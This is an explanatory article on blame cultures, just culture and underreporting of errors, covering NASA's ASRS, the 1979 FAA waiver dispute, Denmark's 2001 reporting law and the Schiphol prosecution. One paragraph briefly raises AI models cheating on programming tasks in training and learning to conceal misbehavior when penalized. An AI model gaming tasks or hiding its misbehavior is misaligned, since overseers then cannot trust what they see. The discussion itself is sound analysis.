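# Blame, just culture and the underreporting of errors in organizations

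## Why people do not report errors, and what a just culture is

Underreporting is the gap between the errors and incidents that occur in an organization and those that people report. It matters most in work where a mistake can kill, such as flying, nursing or running trains. Managers there see little of the work, and they learn about most errors only if the people who made or saw them speak up. Those people have less reason to speak if an employer, a regulator or a prosecutor can use the report against them. How an organization should treat someone who admits a mistake is therefore a question of safety as well as fairness. In *Just culture*, the safety researcher Sidney Dekker (2008) traces the concern to the 1970s. He writes that people began to see disasters such as the collision of two Boeing 747s at Tenerife as failures of management rather than bad luck, and started to ask whose fault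 they were.

Safety staff most want reports of near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. A crash is obvious, but a near miss usually leaves no trace except in the memories of the people involved. The Leiden psychologist Patrick Hudson argues that the causes of an accident are never a complete surprise, only their combination. *Drawing the Line*, his paper on reporting in civil aviation, describes a Singapore Airlines crew who took off from the wrong runway at Taipei, with disastrous results. Other crews had made the same mistake, one of them the evening before. By Hudson's account, nobody had told the airport, so the airline did not know that the two runways were easy to confuse.

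### Blame, no-blame and just cultures

In a blame culture, people expect to be punished for any error that comes to light, whatever its cause. Marx (2001), in *Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"*, describes a points system that Parkland Hospital in Dallas had recently stopped using. Nurses received points for each medication error, and the patient's outcome counted most, adding 5 points if the error did no harm and 70 if the patient died. A nurse with more than 55 points could be dismissed for gross negligence. Marx estimates that an intoxicated nurse who did no harm could get 10 to 20 points, while a well-meaning nurse whose patient died could get 80 or more.

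A no-blame culture is the opposite extreme, in which an organization promises not to punish anyone for an error they report. The term flourished in the 1990s, as James Reason, a psychologist whose work on human error shaped much of this field, recalled in his foreword to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004). The guide was published by the Global Aviation Information Network (GAIN), through which airlines and governments shared safety information. Reason thought no-blame cultures were an improvement on the punitive ones before them, because most unsafe acts are honest slips that punishment does little to prevent. But under a no-blame policy, organizations had no way to identify people who willfully and repeatedly took risks, or to deal with them.

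Reason's alternative to a no-blame culture was a just culture, a policy that does not punish honest errors but still punishes reckless or deliberate wrongdoing. In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, Reason (1997) called a no-blame culture "neither feasible nor desirable". He argued that a small share of unsafe acts, such as sabotage or working while drunk, deserve sanctions, and that workers themselves would not find a blanket amnesty credible. In a short definition for doctors, Reason (2000) emphasized a shared understanding of which acts deserve blame.

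David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who had worked on aviation safety, brought the idea into American health care with his 2001 primer for hospital executives. In PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007), an interview on a US government-funded patient-safety site, he said that other industries already knew the concept and pointed to New Zealand's civil aviation authority. Marx also wrote in the primer that he knew of no organization, including those that professed to be blame-free, that would not discipline someone for recklessness toward others, which suggests that the no-blame culture was more a slogan than a practice.

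Dekker is the best-known critic of just culture among those who share its aim of keeping people reporting errors. He doubts that anyone can draw the line between acceptable and negligent acts in advance. Negligence depends on what a "reasonable" person would have done, and somebody has to judge that afterwards, knowing how things turned out, so he asks who gets to decide. In PSNet's *In Conversation With… Sidney Dekker, MA, MSc, PhD* (2013), he cited research by Terry von Thaden in US hospitals, where doctors typically found the outcomes of just culture procedures just and nurses typically found them unjust.

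### The decision to report

Marx's primer illustrates the choice with an invented case. A hospital worker draws blood early in the morning from a patient who resents the bright light. So that the light can go off sooner, the worker skips the rule that she must label the tubes at the bedside. She labels them at the nurses' station, picks up another patient's tube by mistake, and the first patient later has a bad reaction to a transfusion. If the worker tells the whole story, the hospital learns that ordinary pressure can lead staff to break the rule, and it might start printing labels at the bedside. But she also admits to knowingly breaking a rule. Marx asks whether, under threat of discipline, she would instead say that she had followed the procedure and did not know how the mix-up happened.

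A person in her position reports when the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost:

p × F + G > q × S + X + W

On the left, p is the chance that the report leads to a repair, F is what the repair is worth to her, and G is any protection she gains by reporting, including from the harsher treatment she could expect if someone else told first. On the right, q is the chance that the report brings a sanction, S is the severity of the sanction, X is the harm from exposure, and W is the work of making the report. Nobody calculates these values before deciding, but the inequality is useful because it separates four reasons for silence that people tend to lump together as "fear".

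Punishment is the deterrent that Reason ranks highest. The reporter's own estimate of q matters here, and one bad story can change it. Reason quotes two managers of aviation reporting programs, who warned that disciplining a single reporter could stop the flow of useful reports. The remedy is non-punitive reporting, in which nobody uses a report to punish the person who made it. It often relies on immunity, a promise not to sanction the reporter for the reported act. Immunity may be full or conditional, for example on the report being filed in time or the act not being deliberate.

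Being identified can be painful even when no punishment follows. Hudson observes that pilots, controllers and surgeons find it hard to admit imperfection, and that reporting a close colleague or a superior brings its own difficulties. The remedy is to hide the reporter's name. The recipient of a confidential report may know who made it but does not pass the name on, whereas nobody knows who made an anonymous report. Anonymity protects reporters better, but Hudson prefers confidentiality because anonymity invites malicious reports and leaves investigators with no one to question. GAIN notes that even confidentiality fails when supervisors or co-workers can work out who wrote the report.

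The effort of reporting can also deter people, even if it seems trivial beside the other reasons. The effort is certain while a sanction is only possible, so a long form at the end of a shift may be enough to stop someone from reporting a near miss that nobody else noticed.

Finally, people stay silent because they believe that reporting won't change anything. In the inequality, p is then close to zero. If reporting brings no protection either, the left side is close to zero too, while the right side still includes the work and embarrassment of reporting, even under a perfect amnesty. Hudson cites a 1990 study by Trommelen at a petrochemical company, where the near misses that staff reported had different underlying causes from the actual accidents. The reports focused on hardware and design, with less about organization and conflicting goals. Trommelen interpreted this as people reporting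 what they thought the company could fix and accepting the rest as a fact of life. If that is right, the belief that nothing will change affects which problems people report as well as how many.

*From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting* (Patient Safety and Quality Healthcare, 2007) is one of the few attempts to find out how much people stay silent from fear and how much because they think reporting is futile. Researchers followed an organization of 1,400 people, 400 of them front-line operators, for two years. At first, operators had to report incidents to a line manager, who typically responded with a reprimand or extra training. About six months in, the organization let them report instead to a safety staff of fellow operators, who alone could connect a person with an incident. Reports became more numerous and more detailed. When the researchers asked why, the operators' main reason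 was that they could now make a difference, not that they would go unpunished.

The interviews also showed that under the old regime, operators were quick to admit personal error. The manager accepted the admission, and both avoided further questions. One employee said, "I didn't tell the truth about what took place," and added that the manager had encouraged this. These operators had responded to punishment by telling an acceptable story rather than by staying silent.

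This is one organization, and it changed who received the report, who could see the name, and what happened next all at the same time. The claim that influence mattered more than safety from punishment therefore rests on what people said about their own motives, and they may not like to admit fear. Still, the claim fits the design of the aviation programs that Reason studied. He found five features behind their success. Three help people trust the system, namely protection from discipline, confidentiality, and a separation between those who collect reports and those who can punish. The other two were useful feedback and a form that was easy to fill in.

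### What a count of reports can show

Almost every claim about blame and reporting runs into the same problem of measurement. Investigators see reports, not events, and

reports = events × reporting rate

where the reporting rate is the share of events that people report. Suppose that staff make 100 errors in a year and report 10% of them. Management sees 10 reports. It then stops punishing honest mistakes and repairs some of the hazards that come to light. The next year staff make 80 errors and report 30%, which gives 24 reports. Errors have fallen by a fifth while reports have more than doubled, and a board that reads the count of reports as a count of errors will conclude that leniency made the place more dangerous.

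The opposite conclusion is no safer, because the same 24 reports could come from a workplace that really had got worse:

| | Errors | Reporting rate | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| After, with fewer errors and more candor | 80 | 30% | 24 |
| After, with more errors and no more candor | 240 | 10% | 24 |

GAIN rightly warns that few reports do not prove an operation safe and that more reports do not prove it less safe. It adds that any increase should count as a healthy sign, but reports can also increase because there are more errors.

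Changes in reporting distort error counts most where the reporting rate is low. Marx cites Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health, who testified to the US Congress in the late 1990s that 2 to 3% of major errors reached hospitals' incident systems. That figure is too old to describe hospitals today. But at a rate of 2%, two more reports for every hundred errors would double the number of reports, even if nothing changed for patients.

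One way to separate the two factors is to count events independently of the reports. British Airways could do this for some events because it scanned its aircraft's flight data recorders for events outside safe norms, whether or not a pilot had filed a report. Dividing the number of reports of these events by the recorder count gives the reporting rate.

A sudden change in the rules can also help separate changes in reporting from changes in the number of errors. If reports multiply within months of a promise of immunity taking effect, most of the increase probably comes from a higher reporting rate, because the number of errors is unlikely to have grown as much. This inference is weaker if the duty to report, or the definition of a reportable event, changed on the same day. It also doesn't show whether the work became safer.

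Some studies rely on serious events, which are harder to hide. Reason reports that British Airways pilots filed more than three times as many safety reports in 1995 as in 1990, while reports in the severe and high-risk categories fell by two-thirds between the first half of 1993 and the first half of 1995. This is the pattern one would hope to see, but there is no comparison airline, and grading a report as severe is itself a judgment. In very safe industries, serious events are also so rare that counting them provides little evidence. The two-year study of operators cites a review by Salas and colleagues of 58 studies of safety interventions. They found that effects on organizational learning could not be demonstrated because they were too hard to separate from other influences.

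### The case for sanctions

The simplest argument for punishing errors is that it deters them. In 1996 a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed after mechanics had loaded oxygen generators into its hold without safety caps, and 110 people died. The editor of *Aviation Week and Space Technology* supported criminal charges, arguing that people need some fear of prosecution if they do their jobs badly. Dekker, who quotes him, replies that such threats deter people from reporting errors, not from making them.

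Both can be right about different people. Marx accepts that punishment deters those who knowingly take risks. The dispute is over inadvertent mistakes, and his primer sets out both sides. One argument is that the threat of punishment cannot deter people from taking a risk they do not see. The commentary to the Model Penal Code, an American template for criminal law, replies that the threat has its effect earlier, because people who know they may be punished even for carelessness have an extra motive to take care before they act. Hudson says there is no evidence of this among aviation professionals, who already hold themselves to a higher standard than the law does. But evidence either way would be hard to get, because if prosecutions reduce reporting, the reports cannot show whether prosecutions also reduce errors.

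Sanctions also serve the people harmed. Hudson points out that a prosecutor represents those who suffered and makes sure that what happened becomes public, which a confidential reporting scheme does not do. Marx would separate compensation from punishment, as New Zealand does. There, a public scheme pays injured patients, and the authorities deal with reckless practitioners. This provides compensation, but it may not satisfy a family that wants someone held accountable for a death.

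Another worry is that immunity protects the careless. Robert Wachter, the physician who interviewed Dekker for PSNet, asked him about surgeons who do not believe in checklists and staff who keep "forgetting" to clean their hands. Dekker would punish them only after ruling out every reasonable explanation in the system around them. Wachter wondered whether that lets a worker excuse himself because he dislikes the color of the soap. His objection is fair, because no workplace is free of defects, and a manager who must first remove them all will never address the individual's conduct.

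A just culture is meant to keep punishment as a deterrent for culpable acts and drop it for honest errors. In his foreword for GAIN, Reason estimated that only about 10% of the actions that contribute to bad events are culpable, based on the experience of several aviation organizations. If that figure is right, the great majority of people have nothing to fear from reporting, but they have to know this beforehand. Organizations have devised tests to sort honest errors from culpable ones, but someone who cannot predict the result may keep quiet even if the test would have cleared them.

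Developers of AI models face a related choice. When a model misbehaves in training, for example by cheating on a programming task, they can penalize the misbehavior they detect and also what the model itself discloses. They hope this will remove the model's tendency to behave that way. But the amount of misbehavior they see is again the product of how often the model misbehaves and how often they find out, so a penalty that lowers it might have removed the tendency or taught the model to conceal it.

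## Immunity for pilots who report their own errors

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain in northern Virginia on its approach to Dulles Airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *ASRS*, a paper on the reporting system that followed, the United pilots discovered their error after landing and reported it to a new program inside their company. United then warned its own pilots but had no way to warn TWA's.

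The United pilots, unlike the crews at Taipei, had spoken up, but the warning did not reach the people who needed it. It may have reached the regulator. In *Nuclear-Power-Safety Reporting System*, a study of whether the nuclear industry should copy the aviation scheme, Finlayson and Ims (1983) write that United notified the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). *Secret is safe*, an article from the US pilots' association AOPA, mentions that the agency denied this.

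The crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which the FAA funds and NASA runs. Since April 1976, anyone in US aviation has been able to use it to report things that went wrong, including their own errors, and often avoid a penalty for those errors.

### Immunity that pilots did not trust

The FAA had tried immunity before. In *Near Midair Collision Study* (1968), a circular to pilots and controllers, the agency explained that many people didn't report near collisions because they feared enforcement action. From January 1968 it promised to take no action against anyone involved in a reported near midair collision, even if an investigation later disclosed a violation. It also promised to keep names from the public on request, but the FAA itself still received the reports with names included.

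The FAA planned this as a one-year study. In *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1968), it called the reporting successful and extended the study by a year. A 1969 circular with the same title added two more years. The FAA ended the immunity on 31 December 1971, and its next circular, also called *Near Midair Collision Reporting*, merely encouraged people to keep reporting.

Accounts of the policy's results conflict, although its clear start and end dates should make it a good test of immunity. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, a law journal article that draws on congressional testimony, writes that the FAA withdrew the immunity after about a year, that reports then fell dramatically and that the FAA abandoned the scheme. The FAA's circulars, however, show that the immunity lasted four years. Finlayson and Ims say that pilots were apathetic even while immunity was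 promised, because they lacked confidence in the promise. Neither Eisenbraun nor the circulars give yearly counts. Reports plausibly fell after 1971, but the evidence is testimony from people who were defending immunity in a later program.

Counts of near midair collisions from the 1980s were also unreliable. After a strike in 1981, the government dismissed three-quarters of the country's air traffic controllers, and the FAA pointed to falling numbers of these reports as a sign that flying was as safe as before. In *Aviation Safety*, a briefing for Congress, Moore (1987) describes how a consumer group obtained the field reports from three of the FAA's nine regions and found that many of the pilots' reports had never entered the agency's database. The FAA later raised its count for 1983 from 286 to 475, and for 1984 from 299 to 589.

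In April 1975, less than five months after the TWA crash, the FAA started a broader scheme, the Aviation Safety Reporting Program. William Reynard writes in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that the FAA waived discipline for anyone who reported promptly, and for others involved, unless the event was a crime or an accident or involved recklessness, willful misconduct or gross negligence. Pilots still held back, because the reports went to the agency that could punish them. Eisenbraun adds that they believed the FAA had manipulated or left out data they had supplied for the near-midair study.

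The FAA then asked NASA to receive the reports. NASA had no power to punish pilots, and its researchers wanted the data for their work on human error. The pilots' and controllers' organizations would not recommend the new system to their members until the FAA agreed that the database would not identify airlines or models of aircraft. ASRS opened on 15 April 1976. In *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976) counted 1,464 reports in the first quarter.

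Eisenbraun reports that the volume of reports rose about tenfold when NASA took over. He treats this as apparent confirmation that immunity was critical, but the FAA's own program had offered much the same immunity and failed. The main changes were that NASA received the reports and that the organizations whose members would write them backed the program.

### What happens to a report

One early report came from a pilot flying toward Las Vegas on a moonless night. A controller had cleared him to descend to 3,500 feet. He became worried about the terrain and asked at least three times for the minimum safe altitude before the controller told him it was 4,800 feet.

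A pilot reporting an error fills in a form with a checklist, a space for the story and a detachable strip for name and contact details. NASA first screens the report. It sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the accident investigators and the FAA, with the name attached in both cases. Finlayson and Ims note that NASA does not screen for violations of flying regulations, because that would make pilots and controllers less willing to report. The screener also picks out anything urgent.

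The report then goes to an analyst, often a retired pilot or controller, who may telephone the reporter to clear up details. In 1979 the analysts needed to call about 16% of reporters and reached about 70% of those. These calls are the reason the form includes a name, and NASA removes the name only after the analyst has had the chance to call.

The analyst then date-stamps the strip and mails it back to the pilot as proof of the report. NASA keeps no copy of the strip. It also deletes the names of people and companies from the text and replaces airport names with "ZZZ". A report to ASRS is therefore confidential for the first few days and anonymous afterwards. In Reynard's time, the strip came back with blank forms, a letter of thanks and the latest ASRS newsletter, because he thought most people would stop reporting if they saw no results.

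Finally, the analyst codes the report for the database. If the report points to a hazard that someone could fix, NASA alerts that person or organization. The Las Vegas report was the second to describe the same problem. NASA told the FAA, which changed its procedures there.

Most reports have no such visible result. In February 2026, ASRS received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts. *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Connell, 2016), a presentation by the program's then director, lists what happened to the 2,212 alerts issued from 2006 to 2015. Recipients answered 939 of them. In 21% of the answers they had acted because of the alert, and in 11% they had started to. NASA therefore knew of about 300 alerts, or one in seven of those issued, that led to action. Recipients disputed the facts in 22% of the answers, and in 12% they had too little information to act. Some of these problems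 probably result from confidentiality, because by the time a recipient answers, nobody can go back to the reporter. Analysts also may not check a story with other people.

### The ban on using reports and the waiver of penalties

A federal regulation forbids the FAA to use an ASRS report, or anything derived from it, in an enforcement action, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. Reynard calls this "use immunity". The FAA also waives the penalty if it discovers a violation some other way and the pilot had reported it in time. He calls this "transactional immunity", and it is the part of ASRS that amounts to immunity in the usual sense.

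Suppose a pilot strays from an assigned altitude and reports it. If nobody else noticed, the FAA never learns who the pilot was. If a controller saw the deviation on radar, the FAA can open a case based on the controller's evidence. The FAA can't obtain the report, but the pilot can avoid a fine or suspension by producing the strip that proves the report was filed.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the circular known as AC 00-46F, sets four conditions for the waiver:

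- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or an FAA action that reveals a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have.

The FAA may still record a finding of violation. Under the five-year condition, a pilot with such a finding on record cannot get a waiver for the next mistake.

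Excluding deliberate acts fits the idea of a just culture, but excluding accidents fits less well. If two pilots make the same honest slip and only one has an accident, that pilot loses both the waiver and the confidentiality. The points system at Parkland Hospital similarly gave more weight to the outcome than to the conduct. Reynard's explanation is that ASRS cannot put itself above the law by withholding information about accidents.

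In the inequality for the decision to report, the ban on use and the confidentiality reduce q, the chance that the report itself brings a sanction. The waiver increases G, the protection a pilot gains by reporting. But G matters only to a pilot who thinks the FAA might find out anyway. The waiver therefore probably brings in mostly reports of errors that someone else could have seen, while confidentiality matters for errors that only the pilot knows about.

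### The dispute of 1979

The original waiver was much broader. One timely report protected everyone involved in the incident, whoever had filed it. The FAA had 45 days to ask NASA whether it held a report. The waiver applied if NASA held one or if the FAA missed the deadline.

In March 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, announced that he would abolish the waiver. He would keep reports confidential and punish only violations that the FAA discovered from other sources. "Freedom from self-incrimination is one thing and freedom from accountability is quite another," he said. Eisenbraun sets out Bond's case. In 1976 and 1977 the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots, and the immunity had blocked another 116. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. Bond also thought the FAA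 would lose little if ASRS collapsed, because the FAA's regional directors said they had learned nothing significant from it.

John Winant, who chaired the ASRS advisory committee, replied that the abuses were insignificant. ASRS managers had examined a third of the queries the FAA sent in 1978. Of about 3,300 queries, 175 matched a report. In 21 of those 175, the waiver did not apply, because the act was deliberate or otherwise excluded, but the FAA's staff had apparently not realized they could proceed. Congressman John Burton, whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, found that 28% of the blocked actions had failed because the FAA did not query NASA within 45 days.

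Winant's figures are compatible with Bond's. Bond was counting airline pilots against whom the FAA would otherwise have acted, and 116 out of 440 is 26%. The 3,300 queries presumably included many incidents that would have come to nothing anyway, so the 5% match rate is a poor measure of how many punishable pilots escaped. Burton's point is stronger, but even after removing his 28%, the waiver blocked about 84 actions, nearly a fifth of the total.

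What the FAA got in return is less clear. A pilot who files only for self-protection still supplies information, so the blank forms weren't purely an abuse. Bond could answer that such a pilot reports what the FAA is likely to hear about anyway. But a radar record shows only that an aircraft left its altitude, not why, and Reynard considered the pilot's explanation the main reason for having ASRS. Bond also noted that observers and third parties reported six in ten of the incidents involving human error, and he concluded that ASRS could do without the waiver. John Leyden, the president of the controllers' union, disagreed. He thought controllers would hesitate to report if doing so could get a colleague or a pilot punished. Under the original rule, a controller's report protected the colleague too.

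Many pilots also misunderstood the plan. The president of the Air Line Pilots Association said that nobody would provide detailed information and "then have the FAA build a case against him". Under Bond's plan, the FAA could not do that because it would never see the report. But Bond had announced the plan in the same speech as a crackdown on violators, with fines of up to $25,000. Burton had asked him beforehand whether he could safely assume that suspicious users would understand the difference between losing immunity and losing confidentiality.

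Burton's subcommittee held a hearing on 3 April and, unsatisfied with Bond's answers, called him back for another. Before the second hearing, Bond offered to delay the change and work out the terms with the advisory committee. Their compromise took effect on 1 July 1979. It limited the waiver to the person who filed the report. That person now had to prove they had filed it within ten days and have no earlier violation on record. The FAA could complete its investigation and record a finding. In return, the ban on using reports as evidence became a federal regulation. Reynard thought that keeping the broader waiver would eventually have ended both the waiver and ASRS.

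### Whether immunity or confidentiality matters more

The compromise narrowed immunity but kept confidentiality, so comparing the number of reports before and after it gives some idea of how much immunity mattered. ASRS had received over 17,000 reports by mid-1979, according to Eisenbraun, and over 32,000 by January 1983, according to Finlayson and Ims. The later figures in the table come from *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997) and from Connell.

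| Period | Whom the waiver covered | Reports per year |
|---|---|---|
| April 1976 to mid-1979 | Everyone involved | about 5,300 |
| Mid-1979 to January 1983 | Only the reporter | about 4,300 |
| 1997 | Only the reporter | about 32,000 |
| 2015 | Only the reporter | 92,228 |

Reports fell by about a fifth after the change, but the change in immunity may not have caused all of that drop. Controllers had written 44.5% of the early reports, and most of them lost their jobs in 1981. If their reports fell in proportion to their numbers, that could account for more than half of the drop. However, Eisenbraun expected the new rule to produce more reports per incident, because each person now had to file to gain protection. The number of separate incidents reported may therefore have fallen by more than a fifth.

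Controllers' reports did not recover for a long time. Controllers had sent nearly 200 a month in the early years, but in March 1996 they sent 83 of the 2,568 reports, according to NASA's *Bill Reynard A Lawyer for All Seasons* (1996). Leyden had predicted this, though the workforce was largely new and may have had other reasons not to report.

Confidentiality seems to matter more than immunity, provided that whoever receives the reports has no power to punish. Immunity without an independent receiver failed in 1975, and reporting continued despite a large cut in immunity after 1979. The FAA had concluded from the near-midair program that people's willingness to report depended largely on its ability to keep them anonymous. Reynard thought that a reporting system might succeed without the waiver but not without the ban on using reports as evidence.

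But ASRS has never operated without a waiver, so nobody knows how many fewer reports it would receive if the FAA abolished the waiver. AOPA says that pilots sometimes file reports purely out of concern for safety and sometimes to gain immunity. NASA's slogan, "When in Doubt, Fill it Out!", is close to the advice that Bond complained about.

### Company programs and the limits of the data

According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), ASRS had received over 2.3 million reports by April 2026 and now generally receives more than 10,000 a month. Many airlines now run their own reporting programs, known as ASAPs, under agreements between the airline, the union and the FAA. Staff report to the company, and the FAA gives them limited immunity. In 2016, 254 such programs at 110 airlines and other operators sent reports on to ASRS, most of them electronically. A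 pilot who has reported to the company no longer needs to fill in a separate form for NASA, so the growth in ASRS reports does not simply reflect growing candor. Air traffic controllers have their own program, ATSAP, whose terms replace the ASRS waiver for them. NASA also runs a similar system for US railways.

The company programs can collect details about one airline's operations that a national system might miss. But NASA warns that staff may be less frank when their employer faces legal liability, and that a company may suppress information that makes it look bad. Unless airlines share their reports, pilots at one may also not learn of a hazard already reported at another, as happened in 1974, when United's pilots knew about the problem with the approach to Dulles and TWA's did not.

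Even with so many reports, ASRS can't measure how often errors happen because, as NASA acknowledges, the reports are not a representative sample of events. In the late 1970s, for example, most reports from outside the airlines and the military came from professional crews flying sophisticated aircraft, and few came from ordinary private pilots. A researcher who found more reports of fatigue among airline crews than among private pilots would not know whether airline crews were more tired or just more likely to report.

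No one can count the accidents that the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has prevented. Reynard wrote that it was impossible to document a non-event, though he thought it reasonable to believe that the system had saved lives. NASA credits ASRS with contributing to changes such as the 1981 rule against distractions in the cockpit during critical phases of flight, but many other people worked on those changes too. Corrections of individual hazards are more direct evidence. At Tucson, a controller told a pilot to stay at 3,500 feet after takeoff and later turned him toward a mountain 3,699 feet high. The pilot knew the area and refused to continue under the controller's direction. His report was part of a pattern that NASA brought to the FAA, which then took corrective action. A pilot who did not know the area might have hit the mountain, or might have seen it in time.

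## A Danish immunity law and a Dutch prosecution

The American system has kept its reports confidential since 1976, but Denmark's record shows what happens when reports become public. In 1997 the country's freedom of information act forced the Danish aviation authority to reveal what was in the incident reports it had received. Christensen (2007), one of the authority's directors, says in the presentation *Learning from Incidents* that by 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half the 1996 level. Operators reproached the authority, and the accident investigators stopped giving it supplementary information.

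Christensen mentions publicity but no prosecution or dismissal. In the inequality for the decision to report, the disclosure raised X, the harm from exposure. It may also have raised q, the chance of a sanction, because prosecutors can read published reports. Two years of data don't show how much the number of reports normally varied, but a drop by half is large.

### The Danish law of 2001

Talks with the transport ministry began in 1998, and in 2001 the Danish parliament unanimously changed the law. Denmark's paper for an international aviation conference, *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), describes the new rules. From August 2001, pilots, controllers and others had to report anything that might have affected flight safety. The authority could not lawfully disclose the reports, and prosecutors could not use a report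 against the person who filed it.

The immunity was unusually broad. Hudson quotes Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, who headed incident investigation at Naviair, Denmark's air traffic control provider. By his account, anyone who reported within 72 hours could not be prosecuted or disciplined, unless the event was an accident or involved deliberate sabotage or negligence due to alcohol or drugs. As he describes it, the law would protect a sober controller who knowingly took a serious risk, which makes it closer to a no-blame policy than to a just culture.

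Reports from flight crews rose by more than 75% in the first two years. In 2002 the authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds, 69% of them from flight operations and 24% from air traffic control. The increase lasted, and Christensen gives an average of about 3,700 reports a year up to March 2007.

Part of the growth came from incidents of a type that had previously gone unreported, which made up most of the 870 or so reports from air traffic control in 2002. Nørbjerg's figures for losses of separation, in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, are more useful because controllers already reported these before the law. They reported about 15 a year then and 40 to 50 a year two years after it took effect. Danish air traffic is unlikely to have become three times as dangerous in that time, so most of the increase probably came from controllers reporting a larger share of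 incidents.

However, these figures cannot isolate the effect of immunity, because the duty to report, the confidentiality and the immunity all began together. The earlier drop suggests that confidentiality accounted for much of the increase. If flight reports were still at their 1998 level when the law took effect, a 75% increase would have brought them back to only about 88% of the 1996 number. The law may therefore have done little more for pilots' reporting than reverse the drop caused by the disclosure. It clearly did more for controllers' reporting, but they too became legally required to report at the same time as they gained protection.

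Whether flying became safer is harder to say. The new reports included many cases in which an aircraft might have strayed onto a runway, and in autumn 2002 the authority ran a campaign about such runway incursions among pilots, flying clubs and training schools. Christensen gives these counts for private aviation:

| Year | Reported runway incursions |
|---|---|
| 2002 | 23 |
| 2003 | 52 |
| 2004 | 31 |
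| 2005 | 18 |
| 2006 | 9 |

Christensen interprets this as gradual improvement. But the count more than doubled in the year after the campaign, probably because pilots had learned to recognize and report incursions. It could have fallen later because there were fewer incursions or because attention faded. The problem was largely confined to one airport with a complicated layout and many training flights, so a change in traffic there could have changed the national count. The counts start after the law took effect and are not adjusted for the number of flights. They are compatible with a safety gain but are weak evidence that the reporting law produced one.

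### The Schiphol prosecution

On 10 December 1998, in poor visibility, a trainee controller at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport cleared a Delta Air Lines Boeing 767 to take off while a truck was towing a Boeing 747 across the same runway. The Delta crew saw the 747 and stopped in time, and nobody was hurt.

SKYbrary's *B763, Delta Air Lines, Amsterdam Schiphol Netherlands, 1998*, an entry in an online aviation-safety reference, describes how the mistake happened. An assistant controller had misjudged where the tow was, and she had no screen for checking the ground radar. A new panel for the runway stop lights had ambiguously labeled buttons. The trainee's coach was also doing a supervisor's job. LVNL, the Dutch air traffic control provider, investigated and made 23 recommendations, all about the system rather than the three people.

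The Delta captain had meanwhile gone to the aviation police, as Brüggen and Smeitink recall in *Runway safety at Amsterdam Schiphol* (2014). The prosecutor charged all three controllers with providing air traffic control in a way that was or could be dangerous. In 2000 a court fined the trainee and the coach about $450 each and acquitted the assistant. In September 2002 an appeal court found all three guilty but imposed no sentence. The offense was an infringement under Dutch law, so the court presumed blame and the prosecutor did not have to prove it.

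LVNL was furious and thought the prosecutor should have charged LVNL itself, which had trained the controllers, installed the buttons and written the procedure. The prosecutor, Astrid Nienhuis, still defended the case at a symposium in 2024. According to the Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Report on the Aviation Symposium* (2024), she considered the case necessary because LVNL was trying to keep the police and the courts out, and called it a solid start for just culture. Ideally, she thought, the industry and its inspectors would deal with incidents so well that prosecutors had nothing left to do.

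At the same symposium, LVNL's safety manager, Job Brüggen, said the number of serious incidents LVNL reported about itself had roughly halved. He recalled controllers saying, "I'm not stupid, I'm not going to write myself a ticket."

LVNL's counts are in CANSO's *Safety Evolution Guide*, a document from the trade body for air traffic control providers. They cover reported occurrences that air traffic control had caused:

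| Year | Reports | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 45 | First trial |
| 2001 | 36 | |
| 2002 | 26 | Appeal court convicts all three |
| 2003 | 27 | |
| 2004 | 45 | |

The count fell by 42%, from 45 to 26. The counts begin in the year of the first trial, when the case may already have discouraged some controllers from reporting, so the full drop could have been larger. A count of about 45 would typically vary by six or seven a year through chance alone, so chance is unlikely to explain a fall of 19.

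A better explanation, if one wants to acquit the prosecutor, is that controllers made fewer mistakes. LVNL had improved the tower after the incident, and the appeal court noted this. But then the count should have stayed low, and by 2004 it was back at 45. CANSO adds that controllers reported only "comfortable" incidents and cooperated less with investigations. There is also a rough comparison with other countries. In 2004 Flight International quoted a Eurocontrol official, Erik Merckx, who had not seen a similar drop across Europe. (Eurocontrol coordinates air traffic management in Europe, and its central reporting system was still young.)

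The prosecution therefore probably did reduce reporting, but the evidence comes from one organization, LVNL, which had an interest in the answer because it campaigned for legal protection. Brüggen was prominent in that campaign. Other accounts repeat the claim without confirming it. The journalist Moxon, for instance, reports the 50% drop from a Eurocontrol workshop, along with a comment from LVNL's head, Eric Kroese: "We are still suffering because of it."

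Controllers responded to the prosecution by reporting less. They seem to have concluded that the law treated an ordinary mistake at work as an offense, and that a report would amount to a confession. The severity of the sentence can hardly have deterred them, since it was a small fine and then no penalty, but the appeal court recognized that the prosecution had deeply affected the lives of those prosecuted. The case had not started with a controller's report, so a rule forbidding prosecutors to use such reports would not have prevented it.

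Dutch law did not protect people who reported incidents until 2006, two years after the count had returned to 45, so immunity cannot explain the recovery. Brüggen and Smeitink write that LVNL asked controllers to report runway incursions, and their figures start in 2003. The number of reported incursions rose, and executives complained that it was going the wrong way. Asking for these reports may account for part of the recovery, so the total could have recovered while controllers still kept quiet about their most embarrassing errors. Brüggen and Smeitink write that fear of prosecution will take a generation of controllers to fade.

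### Interviews about prosecution and reporting

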